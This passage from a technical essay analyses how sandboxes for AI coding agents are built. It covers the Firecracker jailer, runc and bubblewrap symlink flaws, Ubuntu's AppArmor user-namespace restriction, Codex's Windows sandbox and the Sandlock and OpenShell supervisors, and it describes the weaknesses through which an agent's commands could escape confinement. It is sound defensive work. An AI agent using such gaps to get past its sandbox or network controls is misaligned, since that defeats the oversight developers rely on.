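The second step matters because a descriptor for a host directory, left open by accident, would survive the change of root and the change of user. In early 2024 runc, a widely used container launcher, had to fix a flaw of this kind, CVE-2024-21626, in which an open host directory leaked into new containers. (CVE numbers identify publicly known vulnerabilities.)

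The jailer leaves no privileged process running, unlike OpenSSH, whose monitor stays alive next to its worker. An attacker who breaks out of the virtual machine and takes over Firecracker finds no monitor to send requests to, only the kernel and an almost empty directory. The jailer must prepare every device and file in advance, because no privileged process remains to provide more later. This suits a virtual machine, whose needs are known when it starts, but would not suit a command that needs more permissions while it runs.

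The jailer itself needs root rights, which it can get from a setuid helper. The documentation of Hyper, a small project that manages Firecracker machines, describes this arrangement. Hyper's main program runs without root and calls the helper, which starts the jailer. The helper accepts only a few values from the main program, such as the machine's identifier and user ID, and validates them. It reads the sensitive settings, including the path of the Firecracker executable, from a configuration file that it trusts, so the main program cannot make the jailer start a different executable.

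### Flaws in the setup phase

Docker, Podman and Kubernetes all use runc by default to create containers, according to CNCF's *runc container breakouts vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025), and runc normally runs as root. In November 2025, Sarai's *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* disclosed three flaws in runc that affected many container systems. Each flaw could let a malicious container take over the host.

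All three involve `/proc`, a directory of virtual files through which the kernel reports its state and accepts settings. Some of those settings affect the whole host, so runc hides them from containers by mounting something harmless over them. In two of the flaws, a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another path) could take the place of an ordinary device file during setup. Runc followed the link and mounted the wrong thing, leaving a dangerous setting writable. Runc was also written to ignore the error if one of these device files was missing, in which case it hid nothing.

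The third flaw let an attacker redirect runc's own writes. Runc writes a security label for each new container, and after a flaw in 2019 its developers made it check that the target was a genuine `/proc` file, but not that it was the right one. An attacker could therefore prevent the label from taking effect, which removed a protection that might have stopped the other two attacks. The attacker could also send the write to a setting that affected the host. Sarai says the developers knew such an attack was possible and had discussed it at conferences, but somebody reported the flaw before they had finished a broader fix.

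That repair took more than 20 patches. It relied heavily on `openat2`, a system call that lets a program tell the kernel to resolve a path without leaving a given directory. If another process moves files or mounts during the lookup, the call may fail and need to be retried. Runc at first stopped after 32 attempts, and under the heaviest load Sarai could create, about 3 per cent of operations failed. The developers then allowed more attempts and set a time limit, after which he saw no failures in over 50,000 tests. They also audited every write operation in runc and found no other dangerous ones.

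Sarai calls these "very easy-to-make logic flaws". Two other container launchers, youki and crun, had similar ones. A fourth, LXC, appears to have them too, but its developers do not count such escapes as security issues because they consider any container without a user namespace fundamentally insecure. The advisory gives some support to that view, since user namespaces that leave out the host's root would have blocked the first two attacks, and running runc itself without root would have blocked most of the third.

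An attacker needed control of the container's image or mount settings to exploit the flaws, so CNCF considers the risk much lower for organisations that run only vetted images. A coding agent can easily fall outside that group because it routinely writes Dockerfiles, the scripts from which Docker builds images. Sarai points out that these can contain the necessary mount settings. Anthropic says that `docker` does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox and suggests listing it among the commands that run outside, which means that a file the agent wrote goes directly to a launcher with root rights.

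Bubblewrap had a closely related but much less serious flaw. In August 2026, McVittie reported in *bubblewrap 0.12.0 fixes writes outside sandbox* that when bubblewrap created a file or directory inside the new tree, it could follow a symbolic link back into the host's tree. An attacker who controlled the contents of an attached directory could thus make bubblewrap create files on the host, but those files belonged to the user who had started bubblewrap, generally not root. The fix again uses `openat2`. It required so much rewriting that Debian decided not to adapt it for the bubblewrap versions in two older releases, according to Debian's *TEMP 1145655 11D6CA*.

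Firecracker's jailer had a similar flaw in January 2026. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-1386*, the jailer followed symbolic links while making its initial copy, so if it ran as root, a local user who could write to its directories could overwrite any file on the host. Versions 1.13.2 and 1.14.1 fix the flaw. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) says that Amazon's own services were not affected because they restrict access to those directories, and recommends the same restriction to users who cannot upgrade. An attacker inside the virtual machine could not use the flaw directly, because it required local access to the host.

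In these cases, a launcher used a path name in a directory that somebody else could change. The name can refer to one thing when the launcher checks it and another when the launcher uses it. `openat2` reduces this risk, and file descriptors reduce it further because a descriptor still refers to the same open file even if someone replaces the name. Bubblewrap 0.10.0 added a way to mount directories by descriptor because Flatpak needed it to fix a race of this kind.

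An attacker can also take over a directory name slowly, by waiting for the original directory to be deleted. Snap-confine, the setuid-root program that builds the sandbox for snaps, the application packages that Ubuntu uses, was vulnerable to this because it relied on a directory under `/tmp`, where any user can create files. Another standard program, which deletes old temporary files, could remove that directory, and a local user could then create a new one with the same name. Qualys' *CVE-2026-3888* (2026) describes how this could lead to full root rights on default installations of Ubuntu Desktop 24.04 and later. The attacker had to wait 30 days for the deletion on Ubuntu 24.04 and 10 days on later versions. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, fixed the flaw in snapd, the package that contains snap-confine. Each program worked more or less as intended, so a reviewer who read only snap-confine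 could easily have missed the problem.

A different mistake affected bubblewrap in April 2026, but only where an administrator had installed it as setuid root. The setuid version used privilege separation, with an unprivileged part of the setup asking a privileged part to carry out mounts. According to McVittie (2026), in *bubblewrap CVE-2026-41163*, the user who started version 0.11.0 or 0.11.1 could attach to the unprivileged part as a debugger and send their own requests, including a type of mount that the setuid version was supposed to forbid. OpenSSH relies on a kernel rule to prevent this, but bubblewrap's developers had left the unprivileged part in a state where the rule did not apply. Version 0.11.2 corrected the mistake.

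Nearly all of these flaws took effect before the confined program ran its first instruction. An agent's commands may still be able to exploit them, even if the launcher exits before each command starts, because a coding agent starts many sandboxes in the same project directory. One command can leave a symbolic link there, which the launcher may encounter when it prepares the next sandbox. The August flaw in bubblewrap would matter to an agent runtime if the runtime passed arguments that made bubblewrap create files below a directory that earlier commands could write to.

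The damage also depended more on where the launcher's privilege came from than on the type of mistake. Runc, bubblewrap and the jailer all followed symbolic links that they should not have. The mistake exposed the whole host when the launcher had root rights, but one user's account in bubblewrap's usual configuration. That is still serious on a developer's laptop, because the SSH key belongs to that account.

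### The dispute over user namespaces

User namespaces seem clearly better than setuid given this record, and bubblewrap's developers removed support for setuid mode in version 0.12.0. McVittie argues that essentially all modern Linux distributions now allow unprivileged user namespaces, so a setuid version is no longer worth the risk.

The opposing argument is that user namespaces expose more kernel code to ordinary users. Inside one, an ordinary user can mount certain file systems, write firewall rules and create raw network packets. The kernel confines the effects to the namespace, but it runs the same code as it would for root, and much of that code received little scrutiny while only root could reach it. A bug in that code can give the user control of the whole machine. Murray (2023), in *Unprivileged user namespace restrictions via AppArmor in Ubuntu 23.10*, lists six such vulnerabilities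 from 2020 and 2022. Three involve firewall rules, one involves mounting, one involves raw packets, and one is in the code for user namespaces itself. When Ubuntu announced its restriction, it also cited a Google report that 44 per cent of the exploits Google had seen needed unprivileged user namespaces. The feature is clearly useful to attackers, though some of them might have found another route without it.

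Debian's kernels disabled unprivileged user namespaces by default until version 5.10, and Debian 10 normally installed bubblewrap as setuid root. Debian's *bubblewrap kernel requirements* calls the choice between setuid bubblewrap and user namespaces "a trade-off between different security risks". It cites two bugs in bubblewrap that could give a user root when it was setuid, and one kernel bug that depended on user namespaces. A later version of the file says that the setuid configuration is no longer possible, so an administrator who turns off user namespaces loses bubblewrap. Debian adds that web browsers will not be able to create their sandboxes either.

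A good setuid helper has one advantage, which is that it could expose less kernel code than user namespaces do. Bubblewrap's documentation describes its setuid mode as implementing a subset of user namespaces. For example, it never let users control the firewall, so it did not expose them to the kernel bug on Debian's list. But the helper's developers have to get every check right, and the April flaw broke the limit on what users could mount.

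An agent sandbox's launcher needs a user namespace during setup, but the command it confines usually doesn't need to create another one. A seccomp filter can forbid the command from doing so, which blocks its access to much of the additional kernel code that user namespaces expose. Other programs on the machine can still create namespaces, because the kernel has to offer the feature to the launcher. Chromium is an exception inside the sandbox because it uses user namespaces to confine its own processes. An agent that tests web pages in Chromium may therefore have to choose between the browser's sandbox and a stricter outer one.

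### Ubuntu's restriction and the agent tools

Ubuntu uses AppArmor to control which unprivileged programs can use user namespaces, instead of allowing them for everybody or turning them off. AppArmor is a part of the kernel that applies a profile of permitted actions to each program, usually identified by its path. An unprivileged program can use a user namespace only if its profile permits it. Ubuntu offered this restriction as an option in version 23.10 and turned it on by default in 24.04. Most of the profiles it supplied grant this one permission and restrict nothing else because, according to the announcement, writing complete profiles for all affected applications was not feasible.

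Launchers did not fit this scheme. According to *Unprivileged user namespace restrictions break various applications*, an entry in Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker, the developers planned no profile for bubblewrap because it can start any program in a new user namespace. If bubblewrap had the permission, malicious software could use it as a launcher. The restriction checks which program is making the request, but knowing that the program is a general-purpose launcher is little help in identifying who is using it.

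The same weakness appeared in programs that did have the permission. *Qualys TRU Discovers Three Bypasses of Ubuntu Unprivileged User Namespace Restrictions* (Abbasi, 2025) reported three ways for a local user to get a namespace with full administrative rights inside it. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* acknowledges that any program that has a broad profile and can run arbitrary code can be used to bypass the restriction, and names two that Ubuntu installs by default. Ubuntu does not regard the bypasses as vulnerabilities, since they give a user no more than most other distributions allow, and an attacker still needs a kernel bug. It argues that the restriction still helps when an attacker has taken over a properly confined application and cannot reach a general-purpose shell.

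A year later, Qualys' *CrackArmor* (2026) reported nine flaws in AppArmor. One was a confused deputy flaw. When AppArmor received a request to change its profiles, it checked the rights of the process that wrote the request, so an ordinary user could get a privileged program to write it and install any profile, including one that permitted user namespaces. Several of the other flaws were memory errors in the kernel code that handles profiles, and at least two could give a user root. Qualys also showed that a hostile profile could stop a privileged program from dropping its root rights, the kind of danger that `no_new_privs` prevents with seccomp and Landlock. AppArmor was part of Ubuntu's kernel long before the restriction, so Ubuntu had not added this code to the TCB for the purpose, but its protection against kernel bugs now depended on that code.

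Anthropic's instructions for running Claude Code on Ubuntu 24.04 and later have the developer install an AppArmor profile that gives bubblewrap the permission it needs. According to Anthropic, the profile applies only to bubblewrap and not to the commands it runs in the sandbox. But any program on the laptop can start bubblewrap, which is why Ubuntu's developers had not wanted to supply such a profile. Installing it lets the developer sandbox the agent but weakens Ubuntu's protection against other programs. Ubuntu suggests a more specific profile from the AppArmor project, but recommends it only for administrators who know AppArmor well.

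AppArmor identifies programs by path, which caused a problem for Codex. Version 0.115.0 of Codex made bubblewrap its default sandbox on Linux and used a bundled copy. On some Ubuntu systems the sandbox failed to start because the installed `/usr/bin/bwrap` had the permission but an identical program at another path did not. OpenAI's documentation now tells users to install bubblewrap from their distribution. Codex runs the first copy it finds on the search path, the list of directories where the system looks for programs, and uses its bundled copy only if there is none. It skips the current working directory because the agent can write there and could otherwise supply its own launcher. The distribution's package also brings security updates such as the one in August, but the sandbox's security now also depends on the search path.

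*Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, an independent account of the product, describes an older Codex mode that also avoids the conflict, because it uses Landlock and needs no namespaces, but calls it less comprehensive, though lighter. Claude Code has a weaker mode too, for running inside Docker containers that lack the necessary privileges. Anthropic warns that this mode "considerably weakens security" and should be used only where something else provides isolation.

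A developer who does none of this on Ubuntu 24.04 may have less protection than before the restriction. AppArmor stops bubblewrap from creating its namespace, and Claude Code by default then runs the commands without a sandbox.

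## How Codex on Windows divides its launcher

Windows has no ready-made launcher like bubblewrap, so OpenAI built its own for Codex. The first version ran entirely with the developer's rights. The second divides the work among three programs and adds two user accounts. OpenAI has published the source code and its reasons for the change, so outsiders can study the split's benefits and drawbacks in unusual detail.

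Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that in September 2025, developers on Windows had to either approve nearly every command or let Codex run everything without restrictions. His team considered and rejected three existing Windows features. AppContainer isolates apps whose needs are known in advance, but an agent may run any shell, compiler or package manager. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, so Codex could not have worked directly on the developer's files and tools, and Home editions of Windows lack it. Integrity levels stop a low-integrity process from writing to ordinary files. To use them, the team would have had to label the project folder as low-integrity, which would have let any other low-integrity process on the machine write there too.

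### The first version: a second check on writes

The Codex team wanted a sandbox that an ordinary user could set up without an administrator's approval. Windows gives every user, group and login session a security identifier, or SID. Each file has an access control list that sets what each SID may do with the file, and each process has an access token that holds the SIDs it acts under. Codex creates a synthetic SID, `sandbox-write`, that belongs to no user or group, and gives it write access to the project folder and any other folders named in the settings. It explicitly denies this SID write access to a few subfolders, including `.codex` and `.git`, where Git keeps the project's history.

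The main program, codex.exe, then starts each command with a write-restricted token. This is a version of the developer's token with a second list of identifiers, which here contains Everyone (a built-in group), the login session and `sandbox-write`. According to Microsoft's *CreateRestrictedToken function (securitybaseapi.h)*, Windows checks the second list only when a process tries to write. A write succeeds only if both the developer's account and at least one identifier on the second list have permission.

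| What the command tries to change | Developer's account | Second list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source file in the project | Allowed | Allowed through `sandbox-write` | Write succeeds |
| The project's `.git` folder | Allowed | `sandbox-write` explicitly denied | Write fails |
| A document elsewhere in the developer's profile | Allowed | No permission | Write fails |
| A folder that all users may write to | Allowed | Allowed through Everyone | Write succeeded until OpenAI added a denial |

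Reading requires only the first check, so a test suite in this sandbox can read the developer's SSH key.

OpenAI's *Windows Sandbox*, the October 2025 pull request (a proposed set of code changes) that introduced this version, left the gap shown in the last row of the table. Three weeks later, OpenAI acknowledged that commands could write to any folder open to Everyone, even in read-only mode. Its fix denies the synthetic identifiers write access to each such folder, and Windows applies denials before permissions. But Codex has to find the folders first, and an earlier change had limited its search to two seconds. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of list of prohibitions. OpenAI's *Windows*, the documentation for Codex on this system, still advises users to remove Everyone's write access from any folders that Codex lists in a warning.

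Two other early mistakes involved the identifiers. Codex kept them in a file inside the project folder, where a sandboxed command could overwrite it, until OpenAI moved the file in November 2025. All projects shared one identifier until February 2026, so a command in one project could write to another project that Codex had already prepared.

The network limits were much weaker than the file limits. Codex set environment variables that directed programs to a proxy address where nothing was listening, made Git's SSH connections fail, and put dummy `ssh` and `scp` programs ahead of the real ones on the search path. These measures stopped many ordinary tools, but a program could ignore the variables or open a connection directly. Wiesen calls the protection "advisory" and notes that even well-intentioned programs would bypass it if they had their own networking code.

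### Why the firewall needed a separate account

Windows Firewall can enforce a network ban, but adding a rule generally requires administrator rights. Even with those rights, the team could not write a rule for the first version that covered all of the agent's processes and no others. Firewall rules cannot match the second list in a token, so they could not target processes that carried `sandbox-write`. A rule for codex.exe would not have covered the Git and Python processes it started, while a rule for python.exe would also have blocked the developer's other Python programs. A rule for a user account could not separate the agent's commands from the developer's browser, because both ran under the same account. A rule for particular ports or addresses would have applied to every program.

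A firewall rule for a user account works if only sandboxed commands use that account, so the second version of the sandbox creates two local accounts for them. The firewall blocks outbound traffic from `CodexSandboxOffline` but not from `CodexSandboxOnline`. Creating the accounts and the rule requires an administrator's approval, which the team had originally hoped to avoid. OpenAI calls this version the "elevated" sandbox because of that setup step, although the agent's commands run without administrator rights.

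### The four components

| Component | Account | Powers | Input | What an attacker gains by taking it over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| codex.exe | The developer's | Everything the developer may do, plus use of both sandbox accounts | Model output, project files, settings, messages from the runner | The developer's files and network access, including the SSH key |
| codex-windows-sandbox-setup.exe | Administrator for full setup, the developer's for routine updates | Creates accounts and firewall rules, changes folder permissions | One encoded argument from codex.exe | Control of the machine during full setup, otherwise the developer's rights |
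| codex-command-runner.exe | A sandbox account | That account's rights, without the second check on writes | The command, its folder, its environment and the policy | Freedom from the second check, but not from the firewall rule |
| The child process, which runs the command | The same sandbox account, with a write-restricted token | Reads most files, writes to permitted folders | Anything in the project or its packages | Only what the sandbox already allows |

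OpenAI's *Elevated Sandbox 2 (#7792)* added the setup program in December 2025. The program's argument contains a version number, the names of the developer's account and the two sandbox accounts, the location of Codex's folder, and lists of folders to open for reading and writing. For a full setup, the program creates the sandbox accounts with random 24-character passwords, creates or updates the firewall rule, and changes the folder permissions. It then exits and, like Firecracker's jailer, leaves no privileged process running.

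Before each command, Codex.exe also runs the setup program under the developer's account to update folder permissions. A flag in the program's argument makes it skip the account and firewall steps. The program gets administrator rights only if the developer approves a Windows prompt.

During full setup, however, a program with administrator rights uses input from codex.exe, which runs without them. The December code checked the version number, then used the account names and folder lists it received, skipping only folders that did not exist. If an attacker controlled codex.exe and the developer approved the prompt, the setup program could become a confused deputy, using its administrator rights on the attacker's behalf. Hyper's setuid helper, by contrast, takes its sensitive settings from a trusted file. Codex rarely needs a full setup, for example when it is new to the machine or when OpenAI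 changes the setup version, as it did in January 2026.

The runner only creates the restricted token and starts the command with it. An attacker who took over the runner would no longer face the second check on writes, and might then be able to change the protected `.git` folder or other projects that Codex had opened to the sandbox accounts. The runner and the command use the same account, so the restricted token is the main barrier between them.

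That barrier can interfere with ordinary development tools. OpenAI's *[codex] Fix elevated Windows sandbox named-pipe access* (2026) proposed adding the sandbox account's own identifier to the second list, because the build tool Ninja froze when it could not open a named pipe, a channel between processes. According to the proposal, this would not let commands write to more files, because the account has no file permissions beyond those of the synthetic identifiers. But Windows also uses access control lists for other objects, and the change was meant to let commands open more of them.

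### How a command starts

When the agent asks to run the tests, the components work in this order:

1. Codex.exe chooses a sandbox account according to the network policy and decrypts its password.
2. It runs the setup program under the developer's account to update folder permissions.
3. It starts the runner under the sandbox account with `CreateProcessWithLogonW`, a Windows function that takes an account name and password.
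4. The runner makes a write-restricted version of its own token.
5. It starts the test command with that token, using another function, `CreateProcessAsUserW`.

Wiesen's team had first planned for codex.exe itself to log in to the sandbox account, restrict the resulting token and start the command, but Windows blocked the last step. According to Microsoft, a process that calls `CreateProcessAsUser` typically needs a privilege that usually only system code and services under the powerful LocalSystem account hold. Windows makes an exception when the new token is a restricted version of the caller's own. This exception covers the runner, which already runs as the sandbox user, but not codex.exe, which runs as the developer.

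Starting the runner is easier because `CreateProcessWithLogonW` needs no special privileges, according to Microsoft's *CreateProcessWithTokenW function (winbase.h)*, but the account must have the right to log on interactively. Some companies' policies deny new local accounts this right, so every sandboxed command may fail even though setup succeeded. `CreateProcessWithLogonW` also needs a password, so Codex has to store one for each account.

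A permanent service with system rights could have started the command without a stored password or a runner, but it would have given other programs on the machine a powerful process to attack. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, relies on a Windows service. A disputed report in July 2026 described an attack on it, and Anthropic replied that the attack requires code already running on the host. Codex's sandbox has to assume hostile code on the host, because the agent's commands run there directly.

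### What the split gained

The clearest gain is that the operating system now enforces the network ban. A test that ignores proxy settings and opens its own connection still runs under the offline account, so the firewall blocks the connection without affecting the developer's browser. Only one of the launcher's programs has administrator rights, and it runs briefly and never executes the agent's commands.

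The separate accounts also let OpenAI limit what commands could read, although this was not why it introduced them. By default, one Windows user cannot read another's profile folder. Codex was meant to read whatever the developer could, so the setup program granted the sandbox accounts access to the developer's profile and to common system folders. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped granting access to the developer's `.ssh` folder and a few others because OpenSSH warns when other accounts can read a private key. The change also helps prevent the test suite from reading the key. The first version could not have offered this protection, because its commands read files as the developer.

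A month later, the elevated sandbox began supporting policies that limit reading to chosen folders. If a developer sets such a policy for the unelevated sandbox, Codex refuses to run the command, which is safer than ignoring the policy.

### What it cost

The stored passwords are a new secret to protect. Codex first encrypted them so that only the account that had carried out the setup could decrypt them, which caused failures when one account approved the setup and another ran Codex. OpenAI's *use machine scope instead of user scope for dpapi. (#9713)* fixed this in January 2026 by switching to encryption that any user on the machine can undo. The same change moved the passwords to a folder that the sandbox accounts cannot read, so keeping them from sandboxed commands now depends on the folder's permissions. A mistake in those permissions could expose the password of the online account,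 which the firewall does not restrict.

The Windows accounts, firewall rule and folder permissions remain on the machine after the sandbox closes, unlike Bubblewrap's private file tree. Changing permissions across a large project can be slow, so Codex grants much of the read access in the background. Until it finishes, a shell may be unable to start in the project folder, and Codex works around this with a temporary link to the folder. OpenAI warns in its documentation that the sandbox can stop working after somebody moves a project or changes the machine's permissions.

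The sandbox accounts must also be able to execute the runner without being able to replace it. When OpenAI found that these accounts could not reliably start the runner from the installed application's folder, it had Codex copy the runner to a folder where they can read and execute it but not change it. The setup program stayed in its original location. *Codex Desktop for Windows*, a user's post on OpenAI's community forum, reports that Windows refused to start the setup program and the requested command never ran. The failure inconvenienced the user but did not let the command run without a sandbox.

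Communication between the programs has also become more complicated. Originally, codex.exe wrote each request to a file for the runner, and until January 2026 nothing deleted these files. This worked for one-off commands but not for long interactive sessions, in which codex.exe must keep sending input and receiving output. OpenAI therefore added a two-way message channel to *windows-sandbox* in March 2026, and a second pull request switched ordinary commands to it the next day. OpenAI notes that on Linux and macOS, Codex can generally start and control the sandboxed process without this extra helper. On Windows, codex.exe now has to parse messages from a process in a less trusted account, as OpenSSH's monitor does, and a flaw in the codex.exe parser would expose the developer's rights to that process.

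The pull request for accounts and setup added 1,681 lines across 13 files, including 913 in the setup program's main source file. The pull request for the message channel added 1,656 lines and removed 343, though some of the additions were moved code. Together they added slightly more than the roughly 3,000 lines that Provos and colleagues needed to divide OpenSSH, and that total excludes OpenAI's many other changes to the sandbox. These line counts don't measure how much code runs with administrator rights, since the runner and the message channel never have those rights.

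The new channel also delayed the move to a private desktop. Programs on the same Windows desktop can send messages to one another's windows, so Microsoft advises developers to run restricted programs on a separate one. Codex ran its commands on the user's visible desktop until March 13, 2026, when OpenAI moved them to a private desktop. Four days later, OpenAI temporarily disabled the private desktop because it did not yet work with the new channel. The documentation now lists the private desktop as the default for both versions.

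Some machines cannot use the elevated sandbox because company policy forbids new accounts or firewall changes. Codex can then fall back to the unelevated sandbox, which still limits writes but has only advisory network controls. An organisation that relies on the elevated sandbox to block network access therefore has to check which sandbox each machine is using.

### What remains trusted

Codex.exe keeps all the developer's rights in both versions. It reads the model's output, chooses the sandbox account, supplies the policy and decides whether to send each command to the runner. OpenAI's documentation describes rules that let certain commands run outside the sandbox. If an attacker takes over codex.exe, neither the firewall rule nor the restricted token protects the SSH key. If somebody starts codex.exe as an administrator, it has administrator rights for the whole session, so confining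 those rights to the setup program no longer helps.

Windows may eventually take over much of the launcher's work. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC. Developers specify an agent's restrictions, and Windows enforces them. Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, notes that no operating system vendor had previously offered a native solution for running agents' code. Codex added MXC as an optional sandbox in September 2026, according to Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026), which collects one Codex developer's changes. With MXC, Codex skips the setup prompts of its own two sandboxes, which the developer now calls "legacy". OpenAI would have less launcher code to maintain, but the guarantee would depend on Microsoft's code instead. MXC's network controls are also less precise, because MXC cannot let a command connect to services on the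 developer's machine without also letting it run servers there. When MXC is in use, Codex therefore rejects network policies that forbid such servers.

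## Supervisors and proxies that act for a running agent

A launcher can exit before the test suite starts because it applies only rules written in advance. Other decisions arise while the tests run. A test may try to connect to a host that the developer has never approved, or send a web request that needs a password the sandbox must not contain. A trusted process must keep running alongside the command to make these decisions, and it must read what the command sends.

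The kernel's fixed rules are also too coarse for the web. Landlock can limit which TCP ports a process uses, but not which hosts it connects to. Even a rule that names the host may allow too much because, as Wang and Zheng point out, a service the agent needs may share its address with one an attacker controls. They argue that a useful rule often has to cover a web request's method, which separates reading data from submitting it, and its path, which names the resource. The agent runtime also has information that was not available when the fixed policy was written, such as which tool the model is using and what it did in the previous step.

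### How Sandlock divides the decisions

Sandlock, which Wang and Zheng presented in May 2026, is designed to send as few decisions as possible to its supervisor. It makes each decision at the earliest point where it can do so soundly. If a decision can be made before the command starts, Sandlock turns it into a Landlock rule or a seccomp filter, which the kernel applies without involving the supervisor. These rules and filters cover the directories a command may read and write, the TCP ports it may use when the host doesn't matter, and the system calls it may never make. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide safely, Sandlock denies the request.

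The supervisor handles the rest. It decides which hosts a command may contact, tracks its process count and memory use, and can capture its file changes. It redirects web requests to a local proxy that reads their headers. A developer who builds Sandlock into an agent runtime can also add to the trusted code by supplying a Rust or Python function that is notified of certain system calls and tightens the policy in response.

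Sandlock forks, and the new process waits until the parent has attached the supervisor before it executes the command, so no part of the command runs unsupervised. When the command makes one of the selected system calls, the kernel pauses it and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor can refuse the call, let it continue, or carry out the operation itself and return the result.

Whoever runs a name server can change the address it returns for a host name. Sandlock therefore looks up each permitted name once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps that address for the whole run, so a hostile name server cannot redirect the name later. But a policy cannot use a wildcard to approve every subdomain of a site, because Sandlock needs a definite list of names to look up.

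### Checking an argument and then using it

A supervisor that inspects system calls can approve one action while the kernel performs another. To open a connection, a program stores the destination address in its own memory and gives the kernel a pointer to that memory. If the supervisor reads the address, finds it on the approved list and tells the kernel to continue, the kernel reads the memory again. Another thread in the program, which shares the same memory, can replace the address between the two reads, and the program then connects to a host that the supervisor never checked.

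Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Garfinkel described it in 2003 as one of the classic hazards of sandboxes that intercept system calls. The symbolic link flaws in runc and bubblewrap came from the same kind of mistake, but involved a file name rather than a memory location.

Sandlock avoids the race by acting on the command's behalf. The supervisor copies the address into its own memory once and checks the copy. It then has the kernel duplicate the command's socket descriptor and connects the duplicate to the copied address. Both descriptors refer to the same socket, so the command gets a working connection. The original call never continues, so the kernel never rereads the command's memory, and a thread that changes the address there can't affect the connection. The supervisor also confirms around each read that the paused process still exists, because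 otherwise it might read a different process's memory.

This method works for sockets, but a supervisor cannot start a program on a command's behalf, because the new program has to replace the process that made the call. If the developer's function needs to see a program's arguments, Sandlock first freezes every thread and process that could change the memory holding them, and traces the creation of new processes so that none escapes the freeze. On Linux systems that restrict the tracing feature this requires, Sandlock refuses to start the program. Wang and Zheng leave file paths out of the function's notices and rely on Landlock to check them, because the kernel's own check is not open to this race.

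It is safer for a supervisor to act on a command's behalf than to check the command's arguments and let it continue. However, acting for the command can make the supervisor a confused deputy, with no second check to catch what its own check misses.

### Size, tests and exclusions

Sandlock has about 7,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Bubblewrap has about 4,500 lines of C, and OpenSSH's monitor had 900. The comparison is rough because Sandlock's total includes the supervisor as well as the code that builds the fixed rules and connects the stages of a task. The total also almost certainly excludes tokio, a Rust library for running many tasks at once, which the supervisor uses and which must therefore be trusted too.

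Wang and Zheng tested the policy with ten checks. Four covered reading and writing files inside and outside the permitted directories. Two covered connections to an approved and an unapproved host. Two covered a task in two stages, only one of which had permission to read a private directory. The last two covered attempts to exceed limits of four processes and 64 megabytes of memory. Sandlock gave the intended result in all ten. These checks show that the rules take effect, but none tests how the supervisor handles malformed input or attempts to win a race against it.

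How much Sandlock slows a program depends on whether the supervisor is involved. Under the default fixed rules, the kernel handles established connections without the supervisor, and the database Redis handled 75,200 write requests a second, against 75,500 without a sandbox. That difference is within the normal variation between runs. When the supervisor had to relay each message, the median time for a 256-byte exchange between two sandboxed programs rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, and the slowest 1 per cent of exchanges took at least 114 microseconds instead of 33. Wang and Zheng consider this delay immaterial for calls to a language model, which take between a tenth of a second and ten seconds. It matters more for tests that constantly exchange messages with a local service. A test suite that made 100,000 such exchanges one after another would take about 3.5 seconds longer.

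Sandlock's threat model excludes kernel flaws, side channels, local attackers with special privileges, and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. It also assumes that the supervisor and the agent runtime are trustworthy, so its guarantee does not cover cases where hostile input takes over either of them. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM instead when hostile customers share a machine.

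Sandlock's supervisor runs as a task inside the parent process. If an agent runtime uses Sandlock as a library, that parent appears to be the runtime itself, which typically holds the user's files and the key for the model provider. An attacker who took over the supervisor would have everything the runtime has. Running Sandlock as a separate program would put a process boundary between the two, but they would still need different rights for the boundary to protect much.

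### The four parts of OpenShell

NVIDIA's OpenShell, an open-source runtime for AI agents, puts its supervisor in a separate environment. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenShell as having four parts, then presents its own design, which moves the supervisor into a confidential virtual machine.

| Part | What it does | How the agent can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Takes policies, credentials and instructions from users, and passes on the agent's replies | Only indirectly, through those replies |
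| Compute driver | Places the sandbox and the supervisor in separate environments, such as two containers, and blocks every network path out of the sandbox except the one to the supervisor | Not at all in normal operation |
| Supervisor | Checks outgoing connections, inserts credentials, opens the real connections and relays the data | With every network request |
| Broker | Starts the agent, forwards its socket calls to the supervisor and applies Landlock rules to its files | Directly, because both are in the sandbox |

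The broker is the easiest part to attack, but it has no special privileges. If the agent took it over, the compute driver's block would still leave only one way out of the sandbox, and the supervisor would check whatever came through it. The network guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the broker. The broker does have to apply the right file rules before the agent starts, but after that the kernel enforces them, and neither the agent nor the broker can lift them.

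The supervisor holds the credentials and reads input from hostile code for as long as the agent runs. OpenSSH's developers tried to separate these two properties.

OpenShell seems to have moved its supervisor out of the sandbox. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, an undated page that appears to describe an earlier version, places the supervisor "inside every sandbox workload", where it starts the agent as a restricted child process. The supervisor also filters network traffic, delivers credentials, routes requests to language models and writes the logs. An agent that escaped its restrictions through a flaw would have been in the same container as all of these functions. According to NVIDIA (2026), the supervisor ran completely separately from the sandbox by October 2026.

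According to the earlier page, file and process restrictions stay fixed until somebody recreates the sandbox, but the gateway can update network rules, credentials and model routing at any time during a run. If an update fails, the supervisor keeps the last configuration that worked. This keeps the agent running under known rules, but a permission the user has just withdrawn presumably stays in force until the supervisor can reach the gateway again.

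NVIDIA's October account gives a different list of main components, which includes the gateway, the supervisor and the sandbox and adds a policy prover. The prover uses formal logic to check whether a policy stays within limits set by the organisation. If it doesn't, the prover can identify a specific action that exceeds them. The prover examines the permissions in the policy, so it cannot find a bug in the supervisor that enforces them.

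Wrapping an agent in a secure runtime does not by itself separate the agent's privileges. NVIDIA's NemoClaw wraps an existing agent in this way, but Pirch and colleagues found that its file access checks run at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. They found the same problem in three other products.

### Claude Code's proxies

Claude Code's supervisor mostly handles network traffic. A sandboxed command has no network connection of its own, only a Unix socket that leads to a proxy. When a command requests a new domain, the proxy asks the user whether to allow it, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. An organisation can replace this proxy with its own to apply different rules.

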